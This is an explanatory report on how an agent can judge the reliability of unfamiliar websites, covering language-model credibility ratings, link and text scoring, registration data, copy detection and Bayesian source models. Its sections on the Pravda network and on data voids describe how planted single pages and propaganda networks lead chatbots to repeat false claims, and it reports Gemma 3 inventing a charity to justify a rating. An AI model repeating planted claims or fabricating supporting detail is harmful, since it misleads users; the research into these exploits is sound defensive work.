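The easiest method is to give a language model a site's address and ask how credible the site is. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, first tried this with ChatGPT and later with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released in 2024. They asked each model to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the answers with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues published.

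Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially a less popular one, and only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Smaller models rated more sites but made more mistakes. When Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand, they found that some models had rated sites without identifying them or after confusing them with others. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

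The models mostly ranked the sites similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between models, but their average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, asking a second model adds little evidence, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add little by agreeing with him. Judged against the experts' scores, seven of the nine models also rated left-leaning American sites too generously compared with right-leaning ones.

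GPT-5-mini, a later model, did no better at producing usable scores. When Kondrup and colleagues asked it to rate sites by name, it refused 19% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 0.162. Giving every site the same average score would have produced an error of 0.167. Web search cut refusals to under 6% but lowered the error only to 0.158.

Models that rate a site's reliability may partly be judging how prominent its name is. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five small and medium-sized models to judge the authority of 10,000 web domains. It used each domain's PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to it, as the correct answer. The best model's scores, based on names alone, had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, and adding text from the page usually made the match worse. Prominence has some connection with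 reliability, but judging by it can overrate a popular gossip site and underrate a good parish newsletter.

A model asked to rate a new site from memory should say that it doesn't know, but some models give a score anyway. In examples from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about the site. Gemma 3 rated the same site medium and invented a Californian charity to match the name, with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Llama's low rating matched the human rater's, but Llama would have given the same reason for rating an honest new site low.

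### How reliability spreads through links

Programs that use links start from sites somebody has already rated and pass part of each rating along to the sites they link to. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, built a map of about 17,000 English-language news sites from the links in 103 million articles. They gave each site rated reliable a starting value of 1, each site rated unreliable −1, and every other site 0. One of their best methods then repeats this calculation for all sites until the scores stop changing:

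score = starting value + d × sum of (linking site's score × share of its links that go to this site)

The sum covers every site that links to the one being scored, and d is a discount between 0 and 1. Values of d between about 0.15 and 0.3 worked best, so most of the useful information came from nearby sites in the link graph.

Suppose d is 0.2 and two sites link to an unrated newcomer. A newspaper with a score of 1 sends it 2% of its links, and a hoax site with a score of −1 sends it 10%. The newcomer's score is 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.10), or −0.016, and the program classifies any site with a score of zero or below as unreliable. Sites can't control who links to them, so a hoax site can lower an honest site's score by linking to it often.

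Burdisso and colleagues also tried scoring sites by their outgoing links. This classified 70% of sites correctly, compared with 77% if every site had simply been labeled reliable. Scoring sites by their incoming links classified 82% correctly. Outgoing links are easy to fake because any site can link to a reputable outlet such as Reuters.

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores for 85 sites, but the program's input already included whether those sites were reliable. When the researchers removed that information, the correlation fell to 0.67. PageRank, which uses no ratings, had a correlation of 0.54, so the known ratings improved the estimate.

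A new site that nobody links to scores 0 however good or bad it is, because its starting value is 0 and there are no links to add to the sum. Burdisso and colleagues suggest reading this score as "unknown", but their rule for sorting sites treats 0 as unreliable. A program that applied the rule without an exception would therefore label every new site without links unreliable. An agent should check how many links a score is based on before using it.

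The test also left out many sites, because the map included only those whose articles a public news archive had collected. The map contained 1,630 of the 2,446 sites rated reliable but only 166 of the 1,425 rated unreliable. The accuracy figures therefore describe sites that were easy to find and are weak evidence of how well the method would work on the rest.

Social media could supply some of the missing connections, because people may share a new site before another site links to it. Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024), in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, combined web links with 3.6 billion tweets collected using COVID-related keywords. The combination raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.7%. Fewer than half of their 11,327 rated sites appeared in the tweets, and only 2,475 remained after the researchers removed noisy data.

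Their program was better at finding groups of related sites. Two annotators checked the 20 unrated sites it most confidently classified as unreliable, and judged 18 of them unreliable. Its most confident predictions included six sites that sold dubious medical products, shared a page template and a server address, and frequently linked to one another. A shared template or server can connect a new site to a group like this on its first day, so both are worth checking even when the link score is 0.

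### Combining links, text and time

CrediBench, by Kondrup and colleagues, adds each site's text to the map of links. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a second program turns the links into another list. A small neural network then learns to predict a site's rating from both lists. The table gives results for December 2024, using the best version of each method on each task. The error is the average distance from the experts' score, and the accuracy is for sorting domains into credible and not credible.

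| What the program used | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53% |
| The name alone (GPT-5-mini) | 0.162 | 53% |
| An earlier link-based program | 0.145 | 56% |
| Links | 0.128 | 69% |
| Text | 0.118 | 73% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 84% |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 85% |

Kondrup and colleagues report an error of 0.107, about a quarter lower than the 0.145 reached by the earlier link-based program. They describe a larger drop, from 0.162, but that is the error for GPT-5-mini, which did hardly better than a constant guess, so the link-based program is the fairer comparison.

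The rise in accuracy from 56% to 85% is larger but less relevant, because most of the labels separate phishing sites from legitimate ones. A version trained only on misinformation labels scored 47% on the full set, which is worse than guessing. A program can evidently learn to recognise one kind of bad site without learning much about another.

Text was more useful than links for predicting the experts' scores, and held up better over time. A program trained only on October's links scored 73% in October and 48% in November, as the pattern of links changed. A program that also used text stayed at 81%. This is encouraging for judging new sites, which have text from the start. Following sites for three months improved the predictions very little, so a new site's lack of history makes almost no difference.

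The larger difficulty is that Kondrup and colleagues drop every site with fewer than three links before running the program. An agent looking for information about a county's wells could easily need one of those sites, even if the researchers are right that such sites rarely matter in searches on average. Even among the sites that remain, the best version's largest error was about 0.5, enough to rate a good site as bad.

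### Scoring a site from its articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues designed a program to estimate the credibility of sites with no reputation. It uses a site's articles and their dates, but not the site's name. To build and test it, they collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 100 of these sites low in credibility, 100 medium and 100 high.

The program first extracts the text of each article and gives the article a weight based on its age:

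weight = 1 ÷ (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the newest year therefore counts as 1, one from the year before as a half, and one from three years before as a quarter. Llama 3.3 then answers four questions about each article:

- Is it factual, mixed or misleading, compared with what a Google search finds?
- Is it politically biased?
- Does it use propaganda techniques, such as appeals to fear?
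- Does its headline match its content?

Next, for each answer, the program adds up the weights of the articles that got it and divides by the total weight of all the articles. If a site has two articles from 2026, one from 2025 and one from 2023, their weights add up to 2.75. If only the 2025 article is misleading, the site's misleading share is 0.5 ÷ 2.75, or 18%, where a plain count would give 25%. Finally, a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about these shares, rates the site low, medium or high.

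The share of factual articles influenced the rating by far the most, followed by the share free of propaganda, while page design had no influence. In tests across the whole collection, the program was right 88% of the time with date weighting and 83% without it. Date weighting may not account for all of that gain, because in a related test the unweighted version used article counts where the weighted one used shares. The weighting makes no difference for a site that opened this year, since all its articles have a weight of 1.

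The most relevant test used 60 sites, 20 from each grade, whose articles all appeared after Llama's release. The program rated 92% of them correctly, and its five mistakes were each off by one grade. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same sites from its own knowledge, got 56% right, and random guessing would get 33%.

However, only 30 of the 60 sites were new, and the others were established sites with recent articles. One of the mistakes was about Metro, a British newspaper, so the program rated at least 26 of the 30 new sites correctly. This is a good result, but with so few sites, its true accuracy on new sites could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated all 30, which it hasn't done for most of the sites an agent will meet.

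Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight recent articles per site. In a separate test on 91 sites, all 11 of the program's mistakes involved sites with fewer than eight articles. The rater gave Fox News a low rating, but the program gave it a high one because the collection contained only one Fox article, which happened to be accurate and neutral. Another site, act.tv, had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent one carried 71% of the weight, so Llama's misjudgment of it changed the site's rating.

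A site can meet that number and still mislead the program. Williams and colleagues note that many unreliable news sites often report true information with a heavy slant, so a score depends on which articles the program samples. A dishonest publisher could also post twenty accurate rewrites of agency reports before its first false story.

The program may underrate an honest site that publishes original reporting. It decides whether an article is factual by comparing it with search results, and its instructions allow only "factual", "mixed" or "misleading", with no category for a story that nobody else has covered. If the search finds nothing about a contaminated well, the program may mark the first report of it as misleading. An agent that uses this method should add a fourth answer, "could not check", and leave those articles out when calculating the shares.

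### What registration records show

One advantage of registration data is that it exists before a new site publishes anything. The record can show when somebody registered the address and through which company.

The median domain age in CRED-1, 14 years, can't show whether age helps to tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, because only eight domains in the collection are labelled "reliable", too few for a comparison. This weakens Loth and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from that median, that age is not a strong sign of misinformation. If reliable news sites had a median age of 25 years, for example, a 14-year-old domain would be slightly suspicious.

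The earlier paper *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) includes the comparison group that CRED-1 lacks. It compares 551 disinformation sites with 553 news sites and 555 other sites. The news sites were much more likely to have old registrations, but registration age ranked only 21st of the 33 features in the paper's program. The most useful features were whether the address contains a word such as "herald", which separates news sites, real or fake, from other sites, and how many addresses share the site's security certificate.

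Given one disinformation site and one other site from this collection, the program would rank the disinformation site as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Hounsel and colleagues then ran it for five days on 1.3 million sites from live feeds. They checked 100 of the sites it flagged as disinformation and found that only five were.

Much of that drop probably comes from how rare disinformation sites are. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sites spread disinformation, and a program flags nine of them along with 10% of the other 990. Only nine of its 108 warnings, about 8%, will be right. The program may also have learned to recognise abandoned sites, because all the news sites in its training data were still running but only about a third of the disinformation sites were.

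Hounsel and colleagues thought the result good enough for a human moderator, who could quickly discard the false alarms, and their trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. An agent could likewise treat a flag as a reason to look up the publisher. If it assumed that every flagged site was disinformation, it would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Most of the sites it misjudged would be ordinary small ones, which also tend to use cheap hosting and registration companies.

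### What the scores predict

Nearly all these programs learn from ratings that people gave to whole sites, and the researchers count an answer as correct when it matches the rating. A perfect program would therefore predict the rating that Media Bias/Fact Check or NewsGuard would have given, including any unfairness in it. Those ratings are only a rough guide to whether a particular article is true.

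Because a score predicts a rater's verdict rather than whether the next claim is true, an agent can't copy it into the Beta calculation as an average. It can use a high or low score to set a somewhat higher or lower starting estimate, with a small weight. A model's rating of a site's name and a score based on links both partly reflect how well known the site is, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

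The methods can produce different results for the three-month-old council site. Its name does not appear in the training data of a model that finished training last year. A link-based program will give it a tiny positive score if the founders' old newspaper has linked to it, and 0 otherwise. Its registration record, with a recent date and perhaps a cheap provider, looks rather like a disinformation site's.

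The site's articles are the only substantial evidence of its reliability. Three months of council news should provide far more than eight articles, but if no other outlet covers the council, a Google search will find little to compare them with. The agent can instead check them against the council's minutes, starting with the stories closest to the user's question.

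## Checking whether other sources confirm the claim independently

An agent can also test a claim by checking whether anyone else reports it. This helps most when the source has no track record. If a newspaper's reports of council votes are right 95% of the time, a second report can remove at most five percentage points of doubt. If the agent can only guess that an unknown site is right 50% of the time, a second report could remove most of the doubt, and the agent has little other evidence to use.

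A second report adds evidence only if the two sources are independent, meaning they did not get their information from each other or from the same origin. Ten pages that copied one post add nothing to it, just as the followers in Goldman's example add nothing to their guru's word by repeating it. A list of search results shows ten titles and addresses but not where each publisher got the story, so the copies can look independent.

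### Tracing a claim to its origin

Suppose a user asks whether the ferry to a small island is closing. The agent finds nine pages that say the operator will end the service on 14 March and cut 62 jobs.

The agent should first follow the citations back as far as they go. Seven of the pages link to a travel blog, which links to a notice on the ferry operator's site. According to the notice, the ferry will stop running on 14 March for six weeks of repairs, and 26 staff will work on other routes until it returns. The blogger misread the notice and swapped two digits, and the other pages repeated both mistakes.

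An agent can misidentify where a claim came from if it doesn't open the last link. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

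The other two ferry pages cite no sources, so the agent has to compare their wording, figures and mistakes with the blog's. The shared date is weak evidence of copying, since anyone who read the notice would give 14 March. But both pages also give the figure of 62, which isn't in the notice, so they almost certainly got it from the blog, directly or through another page. Searching for an unusual figure or sentence in quotation marks will often find other pages that copied from the same source.

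Sorting the pages by date helps show who copied whom, since the earliest page is the most likely origin. The date on a page may only show when it was last updated, though, so the agent should look for archived copies when the order matters.

Finally, the agent should check whether the sources share an owner or news agency. If twelve newspapers print the same Associated Press story, the agent has one reporter's work, and the credit may be just the letters "AP" at the foot of the page. Shared ownership is harder to see. When NewsGuard asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, an ordinary-looking English-language site that belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites a French government agency had already identified. ChatGPT did better on a similar question in NPR's test. It said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state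 media and affiliated accounts.

Sources that share an origin can still support a claim if that origin is in a position to know. For example, if a local radio station quotes the harbourmaster as saying the ferry will be back in late April, the harbourmaster probably heard it from the operator. The agent then has only one origin for the claim, but that origin is the company that decides when the ferry sails.

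### How programs detect copying

Comparing every pair by hand takes too long when there are hundreds of pages. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, designed a program that infers copying from shared mistakes. Most questions have one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources working independently will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

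In one example, five sites list where five computer scientists work. Only site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied site 3, and site 5 added an error of its own.

| Scientist | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
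| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because site 3 in effect votes three times.

The program starts with some odds that two sites are connected and multiplies them once for each item that both sites list. Let e be the chance that a source makes a mistake, c the share of its answers that a copier copies, and n the number of possible wrong answers. The multipliers are:

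- for a shared correct answer, (1 − e + ce) ÷ (1 − e)
- for a shared mistake, (cn + e − ce) ÷ e
- for a difference, 1 − c

In their main test, Dong and colleagues set e to 0.2, c to 0.8 and n to 100. With these values, each shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake by about 400, and each difference by 0.2. They also assumed a 20% starting chance of copying, or odds of 0.25. Sites 1 and 2 share three correct answers and differ twice, so their odds fall to 0.25 × 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.017. Sites 3 and 4 share two correct answers and three mistakes, so their odds rise to about 23 million to one.

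The calculation depends on which answers are mistakes, which is what the program is meant to determine. It therefore estimates the true answers, uses them to estimate which sites copied, gives copied answers less weight, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Once it ignores sites 4 and 5, it gets everyone right except Carey, for whom the remaining three sites all give different answers. It then breaks the tie in favour of site 1, which has been right most often.

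Dong and colleagues tested the program on author listings from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 random books against the covers. A simple vote among the shops was right for 71% of these books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and the full program, which also weighs each shop's accuracy and treats similar names as partial matches, reached 89%. When only the ten most-copied shops voted, the result was right for just 58% of the books, so being copied a lot was no sign of accuracy.

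In simulations with many copiers, programs that gave more weight to accurate sources but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote. Sources that shared a copied mistake looked accurate because they agreed with each other. An agent that raises its trust in unknown sites whenever they agree could make the same error.

The bookshop method needs plenty of material to compare, and an agent may have only two short articles. But even a short news story contains names, times, ages and prices, and the same mistake in both articles suggests copying. The agent should give less weight to mistakes that people commonly make on their own, such as quoting last year's fare. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) offers another clue. If a site's accuracy on the material it shares with another source differs sharply from its accuracy on everything else, it probably copied the shared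 part. Language models have made rewording easy, so matching sentences are less common than they were, but rewording usually leaves a wrong figure unchanged.

### Many sites with one origin

The best-known network of this kind is Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, reports that it had more than 190 websites, which published 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. Many of the sites are named after a country or topic, so they can look like separate outlets. But according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, the French agency Viginum traced the network to one IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models* (Kurek, Fellows and colleagues) describes the sites as near-identical collections of news aligned with the Russian state. A claim that appears on a hundred of them may therefore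 be no better confirmed than a claim that appears on one.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also found links to the network in more trusted places: Wikipedia's citations and the notes that users of X attach to posts. If an agent finds a claim on an unknown site and again on Wikipedia, it should check the source in Wikipedia's footnote before counting the two as independent.

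Researchers disagree about how often the network misleads chatbots. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, or about 151 of 450. But only 56 answers linked directly to the network's sites, according to Riddle Russia, a site that covers Russian politics. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a false claim without linking to the network, and the chatbots may have picked up many of those claims elsewhere.

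*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study by researchers from Manchester and Bern, found a much smaller effect. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the network. All 34 answers with links came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. If the network's many articles had influenced the chatbots generally, links should have appeared in answers to broad questions too. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used the network because they found no better sources, a gap known as a data void. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

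The lower figure is better documented, but its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, which the researchers put to each chatbot several times on a single day. Another 13 questions might give a rather different result. The two explanations also overlap, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will cover many obscure details that nobody else has written about, and so will fill data voids whether or not its owners planned to.

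The way the chatbots handled the links is more worrying than the number of links. In 30 of the 34 answers, the chatbot linked to the network without using it to support the false claim. In about a third of those 30, it presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports" without checking who was on each side. Only one of the 30 identified a site in the network as a source of disinformation.

More recent results are fairly encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left a story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did.

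### One page with nothing to contradict it

A data void can also contain a single page. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a test in which Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, posted an article on his personal site that named him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude did not repeat it.

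The chatbots could have detected that the only source for the title was the man who claimed it. A real championship would also have left evidence from sources other than the winner, such as the organiser, the venue and the runners-up. According to Gizmodo, Google later changed its answer to state that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. By then the test was famous, so the correction doesn't show that Google's system would detect the next invented title.

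In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale, with 56 invented claims that each appeared on one page. They collected 504 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page containing the claim turned up in 31% of them. Of the 149 answers that used the page's content, only 27% included a warning.

The user's tone made no clear difference to whether the page appeared, but chatbots warned in 41% of these answers when the user sounded sceptical and in 16% when the user asked neutrally. An agent has no good reason to check less carefully for a user who sounds relaxed. Whenever it finds only one page, it should ask who else could know about the claim.

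When a claim appears on only one page, the agent should look for a part of it that somebody else would have recorded. If the page is the only catalogue of a county's wells, for example, the agent could look for one of the wells on an old map. The lack of other pages isn't evidence that the claim is false, since a genuine catalogue could also be the only page on its subject, with nothing to contradict it.

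### The first hours of an event

Even a national story is a data void at first, because few reliable pages cover it yet. Guerra and colleagues found that invented pages about breaking news were the most likely to get into an answer.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has measured how AI models' answers change once a reliable report appears. Since February 2026 its staff have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

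Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane corrected itself once the fact check was online. Corrections were less consistent in other cases. Grok and one Gemini model stopped describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models didn't. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

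Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI said it didn't match the ordinary ChatGPT experience. The drop from 33 errors to six still suggests that these models often depended on somebody else to check the claims, which an agent that answers in the first hour can't rely on.

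The agent can still check some things itself. Several of the errors involved real footage with a false caption. Grok, for example, said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under missile attack. An older copy of the video would have disproved the caption before any outlet reported on it. The agent can also check whether the airline, fire service or council has put out a statement. If it finds only reposts of one clip, it should treat them as one report and search again later. By then there will be many more reposts, so the second search should look for someone who was there or has a record of the event.

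### What silence shows

When an agent finds no other report of a claim, it should ask whether others would have reported it by now if it were true. The more likely a report would have been, the more its absence counts against the claim. Historians call this inference an argument from silence.

Suppose an unknown site says that an explosion has closed a London railway station. Established outlets would report perhaps 10% of such explosions within ten minutes and 99% by the next morning. If the explosion never happened, the agent will almost certainly find no established report at either time. Finding no report therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 after ten minutes, but by 0.01 the next morning. A claim that started at 50% would fall to 47% after ten minutes or 1% by the next morning.

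Now suppose the site says that a village council has voted to sell its playing field. If newspapers cover only 5% of such votes, the lack of coverage multiplies the odds by 0.95, which lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 49%. Waiting another month for coverage would barely change that. But the council's minutes should record every vote. If the minutes of that meeting are online and don't mention a sale, the claim is probably false.

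The agent should therefore check where a true claim would be most likely to appear, and treat its absence there as evidence against it. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation of the story about Ukrainian soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. It would have done better to search Le Point's own archive, because a magazine's site should contain the magazine's report.

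An agent may also find no other coverage because its search missed it. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that the only rebuttal of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, so an agent that searched only in English would have missed it. Paywalls and slow indexing can also hide reports. In a country where the government controls the press, newspapers may not report a massacre.

The absence of a rebuttal is even weaker evidence. Fact-checkers rarely check claims about a village playing field, so a false story about its sale could stay online for years without anyone contradicting it.

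## Deciding how far to believe the claim and what to tell the user

After looking into an unknown source, an agent has a rough estimate of the source's reliability, some idea of how plausible the claim was beforehand, and perhaps a second report. It still has to combine these into one probability and decide what to do with the claim.

### Combining the source and the claim

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, proposed a simple model for this. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case what it says has no connection with the truth. The reader doesn't know which. Real sources are rarely so extreme, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend this as a minimal picture that a reader can form of an unknown source. It needs three numbers:

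- h is the probability that the claim is true, before the report
- r is the probability that the source is reliable
- a is the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway

If the claim is true, a report can come about in two ways. The source may be reliable, or it may be unreliable and happen to say the right thing. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make it. So:

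P(report, if the claim is true) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(report, if the claim is false) = (1 − r) × a

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the starting probability of its case, then divides the result for a true claim by the total:

P(claim is true, given the report) = h × [r + (1 − r) × a] ÷ [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

A reliable source makes the report only if the claim is true, which gives a second formula with the same denominator:

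P(source is reliable, given the report) = h × r ÷ [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose an unknown site reports that a town's library will close next month. Before reading the report, the agent gives the closure a 10% chance and the site a 50% chance of being reliable. It assumes that a reliable site would report a closure only when it was true, and always then, while an unreliable site would report one half the time, whether or not it was true. In 400 such cases, the 200 reliable sites would make 20 reports, all true, and the 200 unreliable sites would make 100, of which 10 would be true. Of these 120 reports, 30 would be true and 20 would come from reliable sites, so the agent should now give the closure a 25% chance and the site about a 17% chance of being reliable.

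The report therefore makes the closure more probable and the site less trustworthy. The report is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25). A second independent report from a similar source multiplies the odds by 3 again and raises the probability to 50%. A third raises it to 75% and a fourth to 90%.

The first site's chance of being reliable also rises as others agree with it, from 17% to 33% after the second report and back to 50% after the third.

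These figures hold only if the reports are independent. A copy of the first report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability would stay at 25%.

A reference class gives an average accuracy, which the agent has to convert to r. On a yes-or-no question where a is 0.5, even an unreliable source is right half the time, so a source with an r of 0.5 will be right 75% of the time. In this case, the agent doubles the accuracy and subtracts 1, so a class average of 0.7 gives an r of 0.4.

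These inputs are all inexact. If r could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of the library closure after one report is between 17% and 39%. The agent should check whether its decision would change within that range, and here it probably wouldn't.

### How often an unreliable source would say the same thing

The value of a can matter more than r, though it is easy to overlook. The likelihood ratio of a report is 1 + r ÷ [(1 − r) × a], so a report is much stronger evidence when a is small, meaning that an unreliable source would seldom hit on the claim by chance.

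Suppose a boiler needs one of 100 equally likely valves, and an unknown site names one. The site has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable site would choose at random. The report raises the probability that the named valve is right from 1% to just over 50%, and a second independent report of the same valve raises it to 99%. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, two such reports would raise the probability to only 90%. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, because a claim that seemed less plausible at first can end up more credible once several witnesses agree on it.

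The result assumes that unreliable sites choose at random. If half of them would name this valve because it fitted an older boiler, two reports raise the probability from 1% to only 8%. Before counting agreement on a detail as strong evidence, the agent should ask whether an obvious mistake would produce the same answer.

The second formula also implies that a report raises trust in its source if h is greater than a, and lowers it if h is less than a. The library story lowered trust in the site because the agent thought the story was less likely to be true than an unreliable site was to claim it. The valve claim was as likely to be true as an unreliable site was to name that valve, so trust in the site didn't change.

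### Judging a source by what it says

Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating a source's reliability. The first is to compare its past claims with what turned out to be true, as the maker of a pregnancy test does with the test's results. The second is to compare its claims with what the reader already believes, which is the only method available when nobody has checked any of the source's claims.

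The second method seems sensible in clear cases. A site that says the Earth is flat should lose trust at once. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam. People do seem to reason this way. Olsson describes experiments from *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) in which participants lowered their estimate of a source after it made an unexpected claim.

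An agent can mistakenly count a claim's improbability against it twice. After the library report, the site has a 17% chance of being reliable. If the agent puts that figure back into the formula and judges the library claim again, it gets 13%. The correct answer is still 25%, because the first calculation already allowed for the site being unreliable.

The order in which an agent reads claims can also distort how far it believes them. Suppose the site makes two unrelated claims, one with a 10% chance of being true and one with a 90% chance. If the agent reads the plausible claim first, its trust in the site rises, and the surprising claim then reaches 34%. If it reads the surprising claim first and never goes back to it, that claim stays at 25%. Merdes and colleagues doubt that such differences are rational. The remedy is to recalculate from all the reports together, which they consider unrealistic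 for people. An agent can do this fairly easily if it keeps a list of what each source said.

More serious trouble arises when the agent allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, helped to develop a model with this feature. It spreads belief over every possible accuracy from 0 to 1, and t is the average of that spread. When a source makes a claim with probability h, the new probability is:

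t × h ÷ [t × h + (1 − t) × (1 − h)]

The agent then updates the spread by multiplying the weight on each possible accuracy x by x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h), the probability that a source with that accuracy would have made the claim. It then rescales the weights so that they total 1. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) shows that, in this model, a claim the reader thinks less than 50% likely always lowers trust in the source.

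The table applies these formulas to a source that makes the same claim five times, with new evidence each time. The claim is true, but the agent initially gives it a 10% chance. The starting trust of 67% comes from a Beta distribution with counts of 2 and 1, which Merdes and colleagues also used. The last column shows the results if trust stays fixed.

| Reports so far | Trust in the source | Belief in the claim | Belief with fixed trust |
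|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 21% | 31% |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 14% | 64% |
| 5 | 31% | 8% | 78% |

After two reports, the agent thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so it treats every further report as evidence against what it claims. It ends up less confident in the truth than it was before reading anything. This can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where an unreliable source provides no information but never misleads systematically. An agent should therefore treat an unknown source as uninformative at worst, unless checked claims show that it is regularly wrong.

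Even without systematic liars, too much doubt about a source strengthens whatever the agent already believes. Suppose the agent is 90% confident of each of 100 claims, and 90 of them are true. A site that is always right comments on all of them, but the agent gives it only an even chance of being reliable. The agent's confidence rises to 96% in the 90 claims that the site confirms, and falls only to 75% in the ten that it contradicts. Its average confidence is now 94%, though only 90 of the claims are true. Noor and Yang prove that this drift can occur whenever a reader mixes a good source with a less accurate alternative, and that the amount of trust affects the drift's size but not its direction.

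Simulations suggest that judging a source by how plausible its claims are gains little. Merdes and colleagues gave artificial agents ten reports each from a source of unknown accuracy. Agents that adjusted their trust after each report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's, ended up about as accurate as agents that kept their trust fixed at two-thirds. Knowing in advance how often such claims were true helped the agents using Olsson's model estimate the source's accuracy, but improved their beliefs about the claim much less. When the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the agents that adjusted their trust almost ignored the reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of a source with no track record. The earlier *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) likewise identifies conditions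 in which no strategy helps.

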